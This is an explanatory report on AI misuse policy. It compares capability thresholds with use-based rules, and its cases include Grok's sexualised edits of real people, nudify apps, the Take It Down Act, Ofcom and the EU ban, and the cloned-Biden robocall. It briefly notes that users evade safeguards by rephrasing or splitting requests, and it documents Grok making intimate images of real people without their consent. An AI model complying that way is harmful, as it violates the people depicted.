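# Reducing AI misuse: controls on model capabilities compared with measures on systems already in use

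## Two ways to reduce the misuse of AI

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to harm people or violate their rights. Criminals write scam messages with language models, abusers make sexual images of people without their consent, and companies and public bodies run systems that wrongly single out customers, job applicants or benefit claimants. Governments and AI companies have responded with two kinds of rule, controls on what models can do and measures on systems already in use.

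One way to reduce misuse is to restrict a model because of what it might help somebody do, even if nobody has tried to do it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the AI company deploy a new model if the model's abilities fell well short of set danger levels, or if the company had stronger protections in place and had assessed the model again. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new policy still commits the company to content classifiers, access controls and security controls for models that reach its levels for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

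The other kind of measure responds to harm that has already happened. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law, requires online platforms to remove an intimate image shared without the consent of the person shown, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026. The same duty applies to photographs and AI-made fakes, regardless of how capable the image generator is.

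Anthropic's policy is a capability-based control, which is a restriction on building, releasing or obtaining a model that is triggered by what the model can do or by a proxy for that ability, such as the computing power used to train it. The takedown duty is a use-based measure, which is a rule, enforcement action or defence that targets how people use a deployed system or the harm they do with it, regardless of the model's ability. Either can work where the other fails, since a threshold for weapons-related skill would not block a crude "nudify" app, and a takedown duty would not stop someone from using a model to help make a pathogen.

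Capability-based controls mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest ability of their time. These models are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can serve good or harmful purposes, such as finding a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires more protection. Safeguards are the protections themselves, such as filters on answers or checks on who may log in. They depend on someone keeping control of the model, so they can be removed from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

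For use-based measures, the more important distinction is between the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The EU's AI Act defines both roles, and Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used its definitions in *Whose Risks Count?* to identify who was responsible in 9,001 AI incidents since 2016. A person who uses a system privately is not a deployer under the Act. The roles are still easy to confuse, and one public database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers.

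### What counts as misuse

Writers disagree about how broadly to define misuse. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful depends on people's values and that the concept is political, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Their definition requires intent but doesn't restrict who the user is, and their examples include the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition in the persecution of the Uyghurs.

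Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the user must mean to cause harm and must also be acting against the developer's intent. The definition works well for its purpose, which is to separate bad users from AI systems that themselves pursue bad ends, because the two need different remedies. In other contexts, it oddly excludes a police force that buys face recognition and uses it exactly as the seller intended, no matter how many people the force wrongs. It also excludes a developer who builds a harmful product on purpose. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) drops the condition about the developer and covers organisations as well as individuals, but it still requires deliberate use and sets aside biased output that has no discernible actor behind it.

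Civil-rights groups start from the people affected by AI. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of US civil-rights organisations, focused its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* on personal data and discrimination, citing a Pew survey on AI in which 81% of people feared their information would be used in ways they would not be comfortable with. In its *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments*, the coalition backed White House rules for federal agencies' own AI systems. These concerns are about the conduct of companies and public bodies, often without any intent to harm. US regulators have also used the word "misuse" in this sense. A statement that the Department of Justice published mentions a possible rule against "the misuse and abuse of Americans' sensitive data by data brokers". *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026)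 extends the term to anyone who shapes a model's output, if they violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest their decisions.

Comparing the two families of measures requires the wide definition of misuse, which covers malicious, unlawful and reckless use by private persons, companies and public bodies. The narrow definition would exclude a shop that throws out an innocent customer after a false face-recognition match, because the shop made a mistake. Measures that deal with such cases would then get no credit, and capability-based controls would look more complete than they are, because the definition would leave out much of what they cannot reach. Intent is also hard to prove, and the customer is harmed with or without it. The wide definition has a less clear boundary, since recklessness can be hard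 to separate from accident, but it still excludes cases where no user is at fault, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

### The Misuse Chain

Doing harm with AI takes several steps, and a measure can interrupt any of them. Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain, in which an actor acquires the necessary capabilities and commits the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. In one of their examples, spear phishing, an attacker writes a personal message that appears to come from somebody the victim trusts, to extract a password or other sensitive information.

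The attacker first needs capabilities, only some of which involve AI. AI supplies fluent writing in bulk, which in early 2023 already cost about a fifth of a US cent per 750 words. The other capabilities include a list of targets and some knowledge of their working lives. A provider can restrict the AI writing by keeping the model behind its own interface and refusing suspicious requests. But a phishing email reads much like a marketing email, so refusals also block honest users, and a determined attacker can retrain a model to write the messages anyway. The attacker doesn't need a strong model either. SNAP_R, a system researchers built in 2018, used a neural network far simpler than today's language models. It sent tailored phishing tweets much faster than a human operator and, in a small experiment, drew a similar share of clicks. The capabilities that don't involve AI may be easier to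 withhold. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest that companies make it harder for criminals to find the names and contact details of their staff.

In the next stage, the attacker generates and sends the messages. A provider that keeps logs can notice an account that repeatedly generates such messages, investigate it and close it. The prospect of prosecution, if it deters attackers at all, also does so at this stage.

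A spear-phishing message does harm only if the recipient falls for it. The recipient's employer can train staff and install software that scans incoming mail for warning signs, such as a sender whose address nearly matches one in the recipient's contact list. This software doesn't have to detect whether AI wrote the message, which is hard to do reliably. A detector that OpenAI released in early 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If one email in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the emails it flagged would be human-written, and many of the rest would be harmless. Anderljung and Hazell think that the most effective measures against spear phishing may be those that keep recipients from being deceived.

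Bernardi and colleagues distinguish the initial harm, when an attacker breaks in, from the impact that follows, for instance when the attacker sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state. The distinction is useful because defences can still reduce the impact after a break-in. The manufacturer might let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, or it might plant false documents among the real ones.

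The last step is the response. Courts can punish the attacker, and US law provides for up to ten years in prison for unauthorised access to computer networks. Legislators can also move the loss onto a company that can prevent it. Anderljung and Hazell point to credit cards, where a US statute lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. AI companies often lack that reason. In most of the fraud and manipulation cases that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to corporate filings, a user or an outsider had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam adverts on Facebook. In these cases, the loss fell on the victims and rarely reached the company.

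Capability-based controls act at the start of this chain, on the AI that an attacker can get, while use-based measures act from the misuse onwards. Bernardi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction and compare it with climate policy, in which some measures cut emissions and others help people live with the warming that still occurs. Limits on the non-AI ingredients are harder to classify. Anderljung and Hazell group them with capability-based controls, but the lack of a staff list hinders an attacker whatever model the attacker has, so on the definitions above they belong with the use-based measures. The most valuable of these limits act at a chokepoint, a service or material that a harmful act requires, such as a payment network or a supplier of DNA.

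A company's monitoring of its own users has features of both approaches. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's shorter account of the argument, counts it as an intervention on capabilities because it ends in the loss of access to a model. Bernardi and colleagues likewise class the enforcement of terms of service with controls on how AI spreads. But the company is responding to a person's conduct on a deployed service, and it can watch for fraud on a weak model as well as on a strong one. Unlike a spam filter at the victim's end, monitoring works only if the company runs the model itself.

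Where there is a choice, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures late in the chain, because someone who acts later knows what a person did with a model's answer. A developer who sees only a question about ways to break into a network cannot tell whether it came from a thief or a security engineer. They make an exception where the possible harm is very large, where later defences are weak, or where a restriction can be targeted so precisely that few honest users notice it. Nuclear weapons are a precedent: defence against them is poor, so states try to keep others from acquiring them. Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions on capability become less effective over time. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. A rule that applied to all models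 at that level of ability would cover more developers, and smaller ones, every year.

### The 2023 case for frontier controls

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) turned the idea of controlling the most capable models into a detailed policy proposal. Their white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had two dozen authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They feared general-purpose models that could, for example, enable a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. They did not think any model of the time could do that, but they gave three reasons not to wait. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Average performance rises smoothly with computing power, but particular skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to improve suddenly (other researchers dispute this). Users can also add abilities after release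 by giving a model tools or training it further. Second, safeguards can fail after deployment, as users keep finding prompts that get round them. Third, models proliferate. Users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA on public websites within a week of its announcement, although Meta had offered them only to researchers who applied. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Rules for hospitals or power stations that use AI would not restrict a criminal who had a copy of a model. The white paper therefore called for safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences that apply while a model is still in development.

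This diagnosis has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, still describes capabilities that emerge unpredictably, safeguards that users can sometimes evade by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and open-weight models that nobody can recall after release. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of existing systems also needed urgent attention. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington think tanks held on frontier regulation, wrote that such rules would address only a small fraction of the problems AI poses, since discrimination and disinformation do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. They also noted that "frontier" can mean either the newest models or any model above a fixed level of risk, a group that will come to include models far behind the state of the art. A regulator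 has to choose one meaning and then find a measurable proxy for it, such as training compute.

### What to ask of each case

The chain suggests four questions about any measure: who did the harm or might do it, how strong a model they needed, where the measure acted, and what changed afterwards. If the simple network of 2018 is enough for them, no restriction on frontier models will stop them. The last question is often the hardest to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-made scams and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are scarce. Incident databases rely on press coverage, which, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, favours large companies in the English-speaking world. A fall in reported cases may therefore reflect only a drop in press coverage.

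Measures against misuse also hinder legitimate users. A refusal that stops a thief also stops a security engineer who makes the same request, a conflict that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Finally, a measure may miss some misuse, since an attacker whose account a provider has closed may download another model and continue.

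## Sexual images of real people: Grok and the nudify apps

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users a one-click way to edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask for different clothing, and see the altered picture in the same thread. Making a fake intimate image of a real person had usually meant finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that a single public reply on X could do all of this.

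Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026). The editing feature was already live for the last two days of the earlier period, so the fourteenfold rise was probably due more to attention than to any new ability.

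X responded on 9 January (8 January in some reports) by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by 14 January, when X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that showed people who were probably children. Scaled up to all the images, those counts become estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. An AI tool sorted the images, though a CCDH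 spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed".

The estimate for children is therefore based on 101 pictures, each of which represents about 230 on X. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and if the reviewers misjudged the ages of ten people, the estimate would move by another 2,300. It gives a fair idea of the order of magnitude but is not accurate to the last three digits.

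Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. Their total is lower than CCDH's partly because CCDH also counted images of men and children.

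Neither count measures consent. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" covered underwear and swimwear as well as sexual poses, and the group did not look at users' requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the estimate therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with figures that Grok invented from a text description. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, nevertheless described all of the estimated 3 million or so images as "non-consensual". Many certainly were, since large numbers of users used Grok to undress women in real photographs and some of those women publicly demanded the images' removal, but the total is unknown.

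### What still worked after the January restrictions

The limit to paying users sharply cut the number of images, as Conger and colleagues report, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. After 14 January Grok mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis on X, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still generated sexualised images after the user had explicitly said that the people pictured did not consent.

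Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the best measurement of what remained on X. They used ten research accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random moments between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the rate is 2.94%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because X's moderators or users may have deleted some of the images that the team could not retrieve.

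CCDH's 65% and Delft's 3% measure different things, so the drop from one to the other should not be read as the effect of the restrictions. CCDH counted any sexualised picture, including those of invented people, while the Delft team counted only cases with an explicit request, a real person and a compliant answer. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request access to study risks on large platforms, but X refused.

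Their breakdown by user is more encouraging for anyone who wants to police the service. Only 839 accounts were behind the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active were behind a fifth of them. Closing a small number of accounts would have removed a good deal of the abuse the researchers saw, without affecting the other 97% of image conversations. According to TechSpot, X says it permanently suspends accounts for illegal content and treats people who prompt Grok for such content like people who upload it. If so, either X was slow to find the nine most active accounts or it did not regard their images as illegal.

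Removal also worked badly. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on X on 15 January, and direct links to some images kept working after the posts had gone. An earlier audit of X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, tested two ways of reporting an intimate image. Reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals, so X evidently could take pictures down fast.

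### Nudify apps and downloadable models

Nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, were already common before Grok began producing sexual images of real people. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such services, built on open-source image models and usable within minutes by people with no technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate by the publication Indicator that undressing apps bring in over $36 million. Customers do some of the marketing. In six Reddit communities that *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined, 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of those had also posted a referral link, which credits the person who shares it with any new customers.

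People who want more control can download a model and run it themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of image models that reproduce a particular person's likeness. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Their makers mostly used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Training one can take as few as 20 pictures of the victim and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

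All of these services depend on larger companies that could cut them off. In an Indicator audit of 85 nudify websites, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Apple and Google also have policies against such apps in their app stores and have removed some of them. Yet neither had removed Grok by late January 2026, although 28 women's groups had asked them to, and neither answered Engadget's questions about it. Companies that enforce rules at their own discretion may act against small developers but not large ones.

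Pressure from payment firms has had more visible effects, though their value is less clear. In May 2025 Civitai, the main host of the downloadable likeness models, banned models of real people after new laws and demands from its payment processors. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing all kinds of AI models. In the same month MrDeepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, closed permanently because an unnamed service provider had cut it off.

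Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether that closure and the US House of Representatives' passing of the Take It Down Act a week earlier had together reduced the trade elsewhere. They followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the two events. They estimated the effect from any gap that opened afterwards between the deepfake section and this control.

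Activity mostly rose relative to the controls. One site gained an average of 737 deepfake posts a week over its control and 111 newly active contributors. Another gained 103 posts a week in its AI-generated section, but its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. A request board on 4chan gained almost 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was taking images down on any of the sites.

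Some of the growth must have come from former users of MrDeepfakes after that forum closed. But MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its former users are unlikely to explain all of an increase several times that size, though a post on one site may hold more than a post on another. The timing is harder to interpret, because the rise on the first site began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. The study is good evidence against a quick deterrent effect, but it can't show what the removal duty does, because the data end more than seven months before that duty applied.

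### The United States: removal after publication

Besides its 48-hour removal duty, the Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-made one. Both provisions apply after someone has made the image. The removal duty covers public services that mainly host what users post, and services that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

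Shortly before enforcement began, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including X, and opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. On 20 May 2026, the day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to 12 unnamed nudify websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). According to a template of the letter, the FTC objected mainly that the sites gave people no way to request removal, and it told them that the letter was not a formal finding.

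That complaint shows the limits of the removal duty. A nudify site can comply by adding a request form and honouring every valid request, and still go on making nudes. Often the site has nothing to remove, because the customer has downloaded the picture and sent it to a class group chat. The 48 hours can't start until the victim discovers the image, and the duty to remove copies covers only known identical ones, so a new edit of the same photograph needs a new request. But for a victim who has found her picture on a large platform, the Act sets a deadline backed by a fine, which the audit of X found missing.

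### The United Kingdom: the platform and the person who asks

In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful to create one or ask for one to be created. A person who asks Grok or a nudify app for such an image can now commit an offence even if they never share the result. The offence applies to the user of the tool, so the police have to identify that person before they can enforce it.

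Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. They must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know of it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It kept the case open after the changes X made on 14 January, and in February and March its researchers ran their own tests of X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

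The Act does not fully cover Grok's own app. It applies to services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography publishers. If a chatbot makes an image for one person, without searching the web or showing the result to other users, the Act generally does not apply unless the image is pornographic, and then it only requires the service to keep children away. In February Ofcom (2026) therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although the same images fell within its powers if Grok posted them on X. The UK's data-protection regulator has opened a wider inquiry into how X and xAI developed Grok and whether they used people's personal data lawfully.

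Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw or internet providers to block the site. X introduced its own restrictions 11 and 16 days after the feature's launch. The investigation may have hastened the second, but nobody can say by how much, because several governments and much of the press were also pressing X at the time.

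Ofcom faces a different difficulty with small overseas sites. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety group, explained that the regulator can seek a court order only while a site is in breach. A site can block British visitors or go offline, then return once attention has moved on. Fines are also hard to collect from a company with no assets in the UK. Griffiths suggested allowing courts to issue orders before a site returns and having orders extend automatically to mirror copies.

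### The European Union: a ban on the tool

The EU has intervened at the earliest stage. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the supply and use of certain AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban, in Article 5(1), points (ba) and (bb), through a package of amendments in 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text.

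A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such images, as nudify apps are. It also breaks the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a general system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people report. This second condition was plainly written with products like Grok in mind. It applies whether the image appears on a social network or in a private chat, a distinction that hampered Ofcom. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

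The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a nudify business with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. The fine can deter a large company more easily than a small one whose only business is nudify apps. The ban had been in force for three days by 5 December, too soon for evidence of its effects.

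How it applies to downloadable models will depend on what "significant technical modification" means. A base model that produces no nudes of real people until somebody trains an add-on may be lawful, while the add-on looks like a tool with a forbidden purpose. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether 15 minutes of training on a home computer counts as significant.

### Free speech and vague terms

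Rules of this kind can suppress lawful images. The Take It Down Act penalizes platforms that leave unlawful images up, so a platform in doubt has a reason to delete, and people have a reason to file requests against pictures of themselves that are embarrassing but lawful. Platforms have only two days to act on a request, which leaves little time to check it. Automated filters make the problem worse because they classify images without information about whether the people shown consented.

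Over-removal is a real danger, but the evidence from X so far shows the opposite problem. Reports of non-consensual nudity there produced no removals, and a rule that makes a platform answer requests it used to ignore would have to increase removals a great deal before over-removal became the larger problem. The copyright comparison does show that a platform can act quickly when a complaint takes the right form, but it could act just as quickly on an unfounded complaint. Data on how many requests platforms grant, and how many of those they should have refused, would help more than further argument.

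The other complaint is vagueness. People can dispute what counts as "intimate", "realistic" or a "reasonable" safeguard, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover will want to know where the line is. The Delft study gives some evidence of how unclear the line is in practice. Three of its authors independently judged the same 200 conversations under the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.73 on whether the user had asked for an intimate image and 0.74 on whether Grok had supplied one, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So most cases are clear to people who look carefully, but the three disagreed over whether some pictures showed a real person and whether some edits were intimate at all.

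The EU's drafters dealt with part of this by writing narrowly. The ban on images of adults covers realistic depictions of "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities, and exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual act shown. It therefore doesn't cover a cartoon of a naked politician or, it seems, a realistic picture of one in a bikini. That protects satire, which matters because about one in twenty of the people targeted in the Delft data was a politician. But many of the swimwear pictures in CCDH's 3 million may also fall outside the ban, however humiliating they are to the women in them.

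A provider cannot verify that a user who asks for a nude picture of herself is the person shown, so a cautious system will refuse her too. This affects few requests, because users presented themselves as the person shown in only 57 of the 1,526 Delft cases, and some of them may have been lying. Blocking a whole platform would do far more harm. If a site like X were blocked, millions of people who never asked Grok to edit anything would lose access. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

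### Would a capability threshold have caught this?

A threshold tied to general ability or training compute would have missed nearly all of this misuse. The models behind the nudify apps are old and small by current standards, and a hobbyist can adapt one at home. Any threshold low enough to include them would also include most of the world's image generators, and so affect the photo editors, advertisers and game designers who use them. Even Grok stood out for its distribution rather than its capability. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that similar tools existed elsewhere, but that the public nature and scale of the images on X were new. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok posted more images than that every three hours on average.

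The EU ban uses a different kind of test, for one specific function. It is formally a capability-based control, because it restricts the supply of a system based on what that system can do. But it applies to weak and strong models alike, and it depends on whether the safeguards match the foreseeable abuse. xAI could have run such a test before 29 December by giving Grok a photograph of a clothed volunteer and asking it to undress her. This would have taken little effort and given a clear result. The control works for Grok because xAI runs it on its own computers and can change what it will do, as the company showed on 14 January. Nobody can do the same for likeness models that people have already downloaded, so the law can only be applied to the people who use them and the companies that host, advertise or take payment for the results.

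## Cloned voices and impersonation fraud

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person speaking to generate new speech in the same voice. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call that sounded like President Biden. It told them to save their vote for the November election. Biden had not recorded the call, and voting in a primary does not prevent someone from voting in November.

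Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, draws on emails, texts and interviews to describe how he did it. On the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew AI tools. The magician ran it through software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later, for $150. To get voters to pick up, Kramer searched campaign-finance records for the treasurer of a group that was urging people to write Biden's name on the ballot, and had the calls display that person's number.

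Kramer gave the recording, the number and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that places recorded calls in bulk. It had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, about an hour after the scheduled start. The cloned voice was the only part of the scheme that used AI. Kramer also needed a voter list, a false caller ID and access to the phone network, as dishonest robocallers did long before voice cloning.

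### Old laws and a new voice

Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) held that a cloned voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 because no person is speaking the words. Nobody who commented on the question had disagreed. The Act forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed in advance.

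The ruling mattered less for the New Hampshire case than its timing suggests, because Kramer's message was a recording and the word "prerecorded" already covered it. It was less clear whether software that holds a live conversation was covered, since its seller might argue that it is equivalent to a human agent. The FCC refused to exempt such software.

The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. The offence was displaying a false number, so a human mimic reading the same script could have committed it too.

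Punishing Kramer has been harder. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), his lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll outside the voter-suppression law because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name.

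That November, however, a federal court ruled against Kramer by default, under the 1991 Act among other laws. He had never appeared to defend the lawsuit, which was brought by the civic group League of Women Voters and three individual voters. The court awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him from running similar calls anywhere in the country. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, and he has also refused to pay the $6 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

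### The carrier's signature

Phone companies were easier to regulate. Since June 2021, US carriers have had to authenticate calls on their internet-based networks, with some exceptions, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number displayed. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a C means it has no relationship with whoever started the call. The receiving carrier uses the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

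One carrier, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of the fake Biden calls onto the network. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) alleges that it gave 2,000 of them an A, the top caller ID rating, although the number belonged to somebody with no connection to the caller. With an accurate rating, the receiving carriers would have known that nobody had verified the number and might have blocked or labelled some of the calls, though the rating would not have revealed that the voice was cloned.

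Industry investigators traced the calls back to Lingo, and on 6 February the FCC ordered it to stop originating illegal robocalls. The FCC also told all other US carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. A phone company can hardly survive if other carriers refuse its calls, and Lingo, unlike Kramer, settled. It accepted a $1 million penalty, half of what the regulator had proposed (FCC, 2024). According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo must also check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records, and it may give an A only to calls from numbers it has provided itself.

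Those terms also burden honest customers. A clinic that keeps its old number when it moves to Lingo may not get an A, so its reminder calls may look more suspicious to the receiving carriers. The system also verifies only numbers, so a caller who plays a cloned voice from their own verified number can properly get an A. Calls over messaging apps don't pass through the system.

### How much fraud uses AI

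Most people who clone voices to deceive others are probably after money, but the amount they take is hard to establish. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims of online crime, first counted AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them. Victims reported losing $893 million in these cases, about 4% of the total for all complaints, which PPC Land gives as $20.9 billion. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

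Impersonation of bosses and romantic partners accounts for little of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Investment scams account for $632 million of those losses, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts AI-related losses at $19 million for romance scams and just over $30 million for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send a payment. Business email compromise cost victims $3 billion in all, so even if every AI-related case involved a cloned voice, voice cloning would have figured in about 1% of those losses.

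These figures depend heavily on what victims knew. The FBI uses the label "AI-related" to describe the tool behind a crime, and applies it to complaints that mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. A grandfather who still believes he heard his grandson's voice will not mention AI. Another may blame a voice clone when the caller was a stranger sobbing on a bad line. Some victims of investment scams may have mentioned AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading system, which could matter a great deal because investment scams make up 71% of the total.

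SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI also says it may be too low. That is likely, since a good clone gives the victim no sign of AI to report, but other errors inflate the figure, so it isn't a true minimum. A law that gave victims extra help only if they could prove AI was involved would face the same uncertainty. Measures that stop a false caller or a suspicious payment avoid the problem because they work the same way whether or not the voice is cloned.

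### Making banks share the loss

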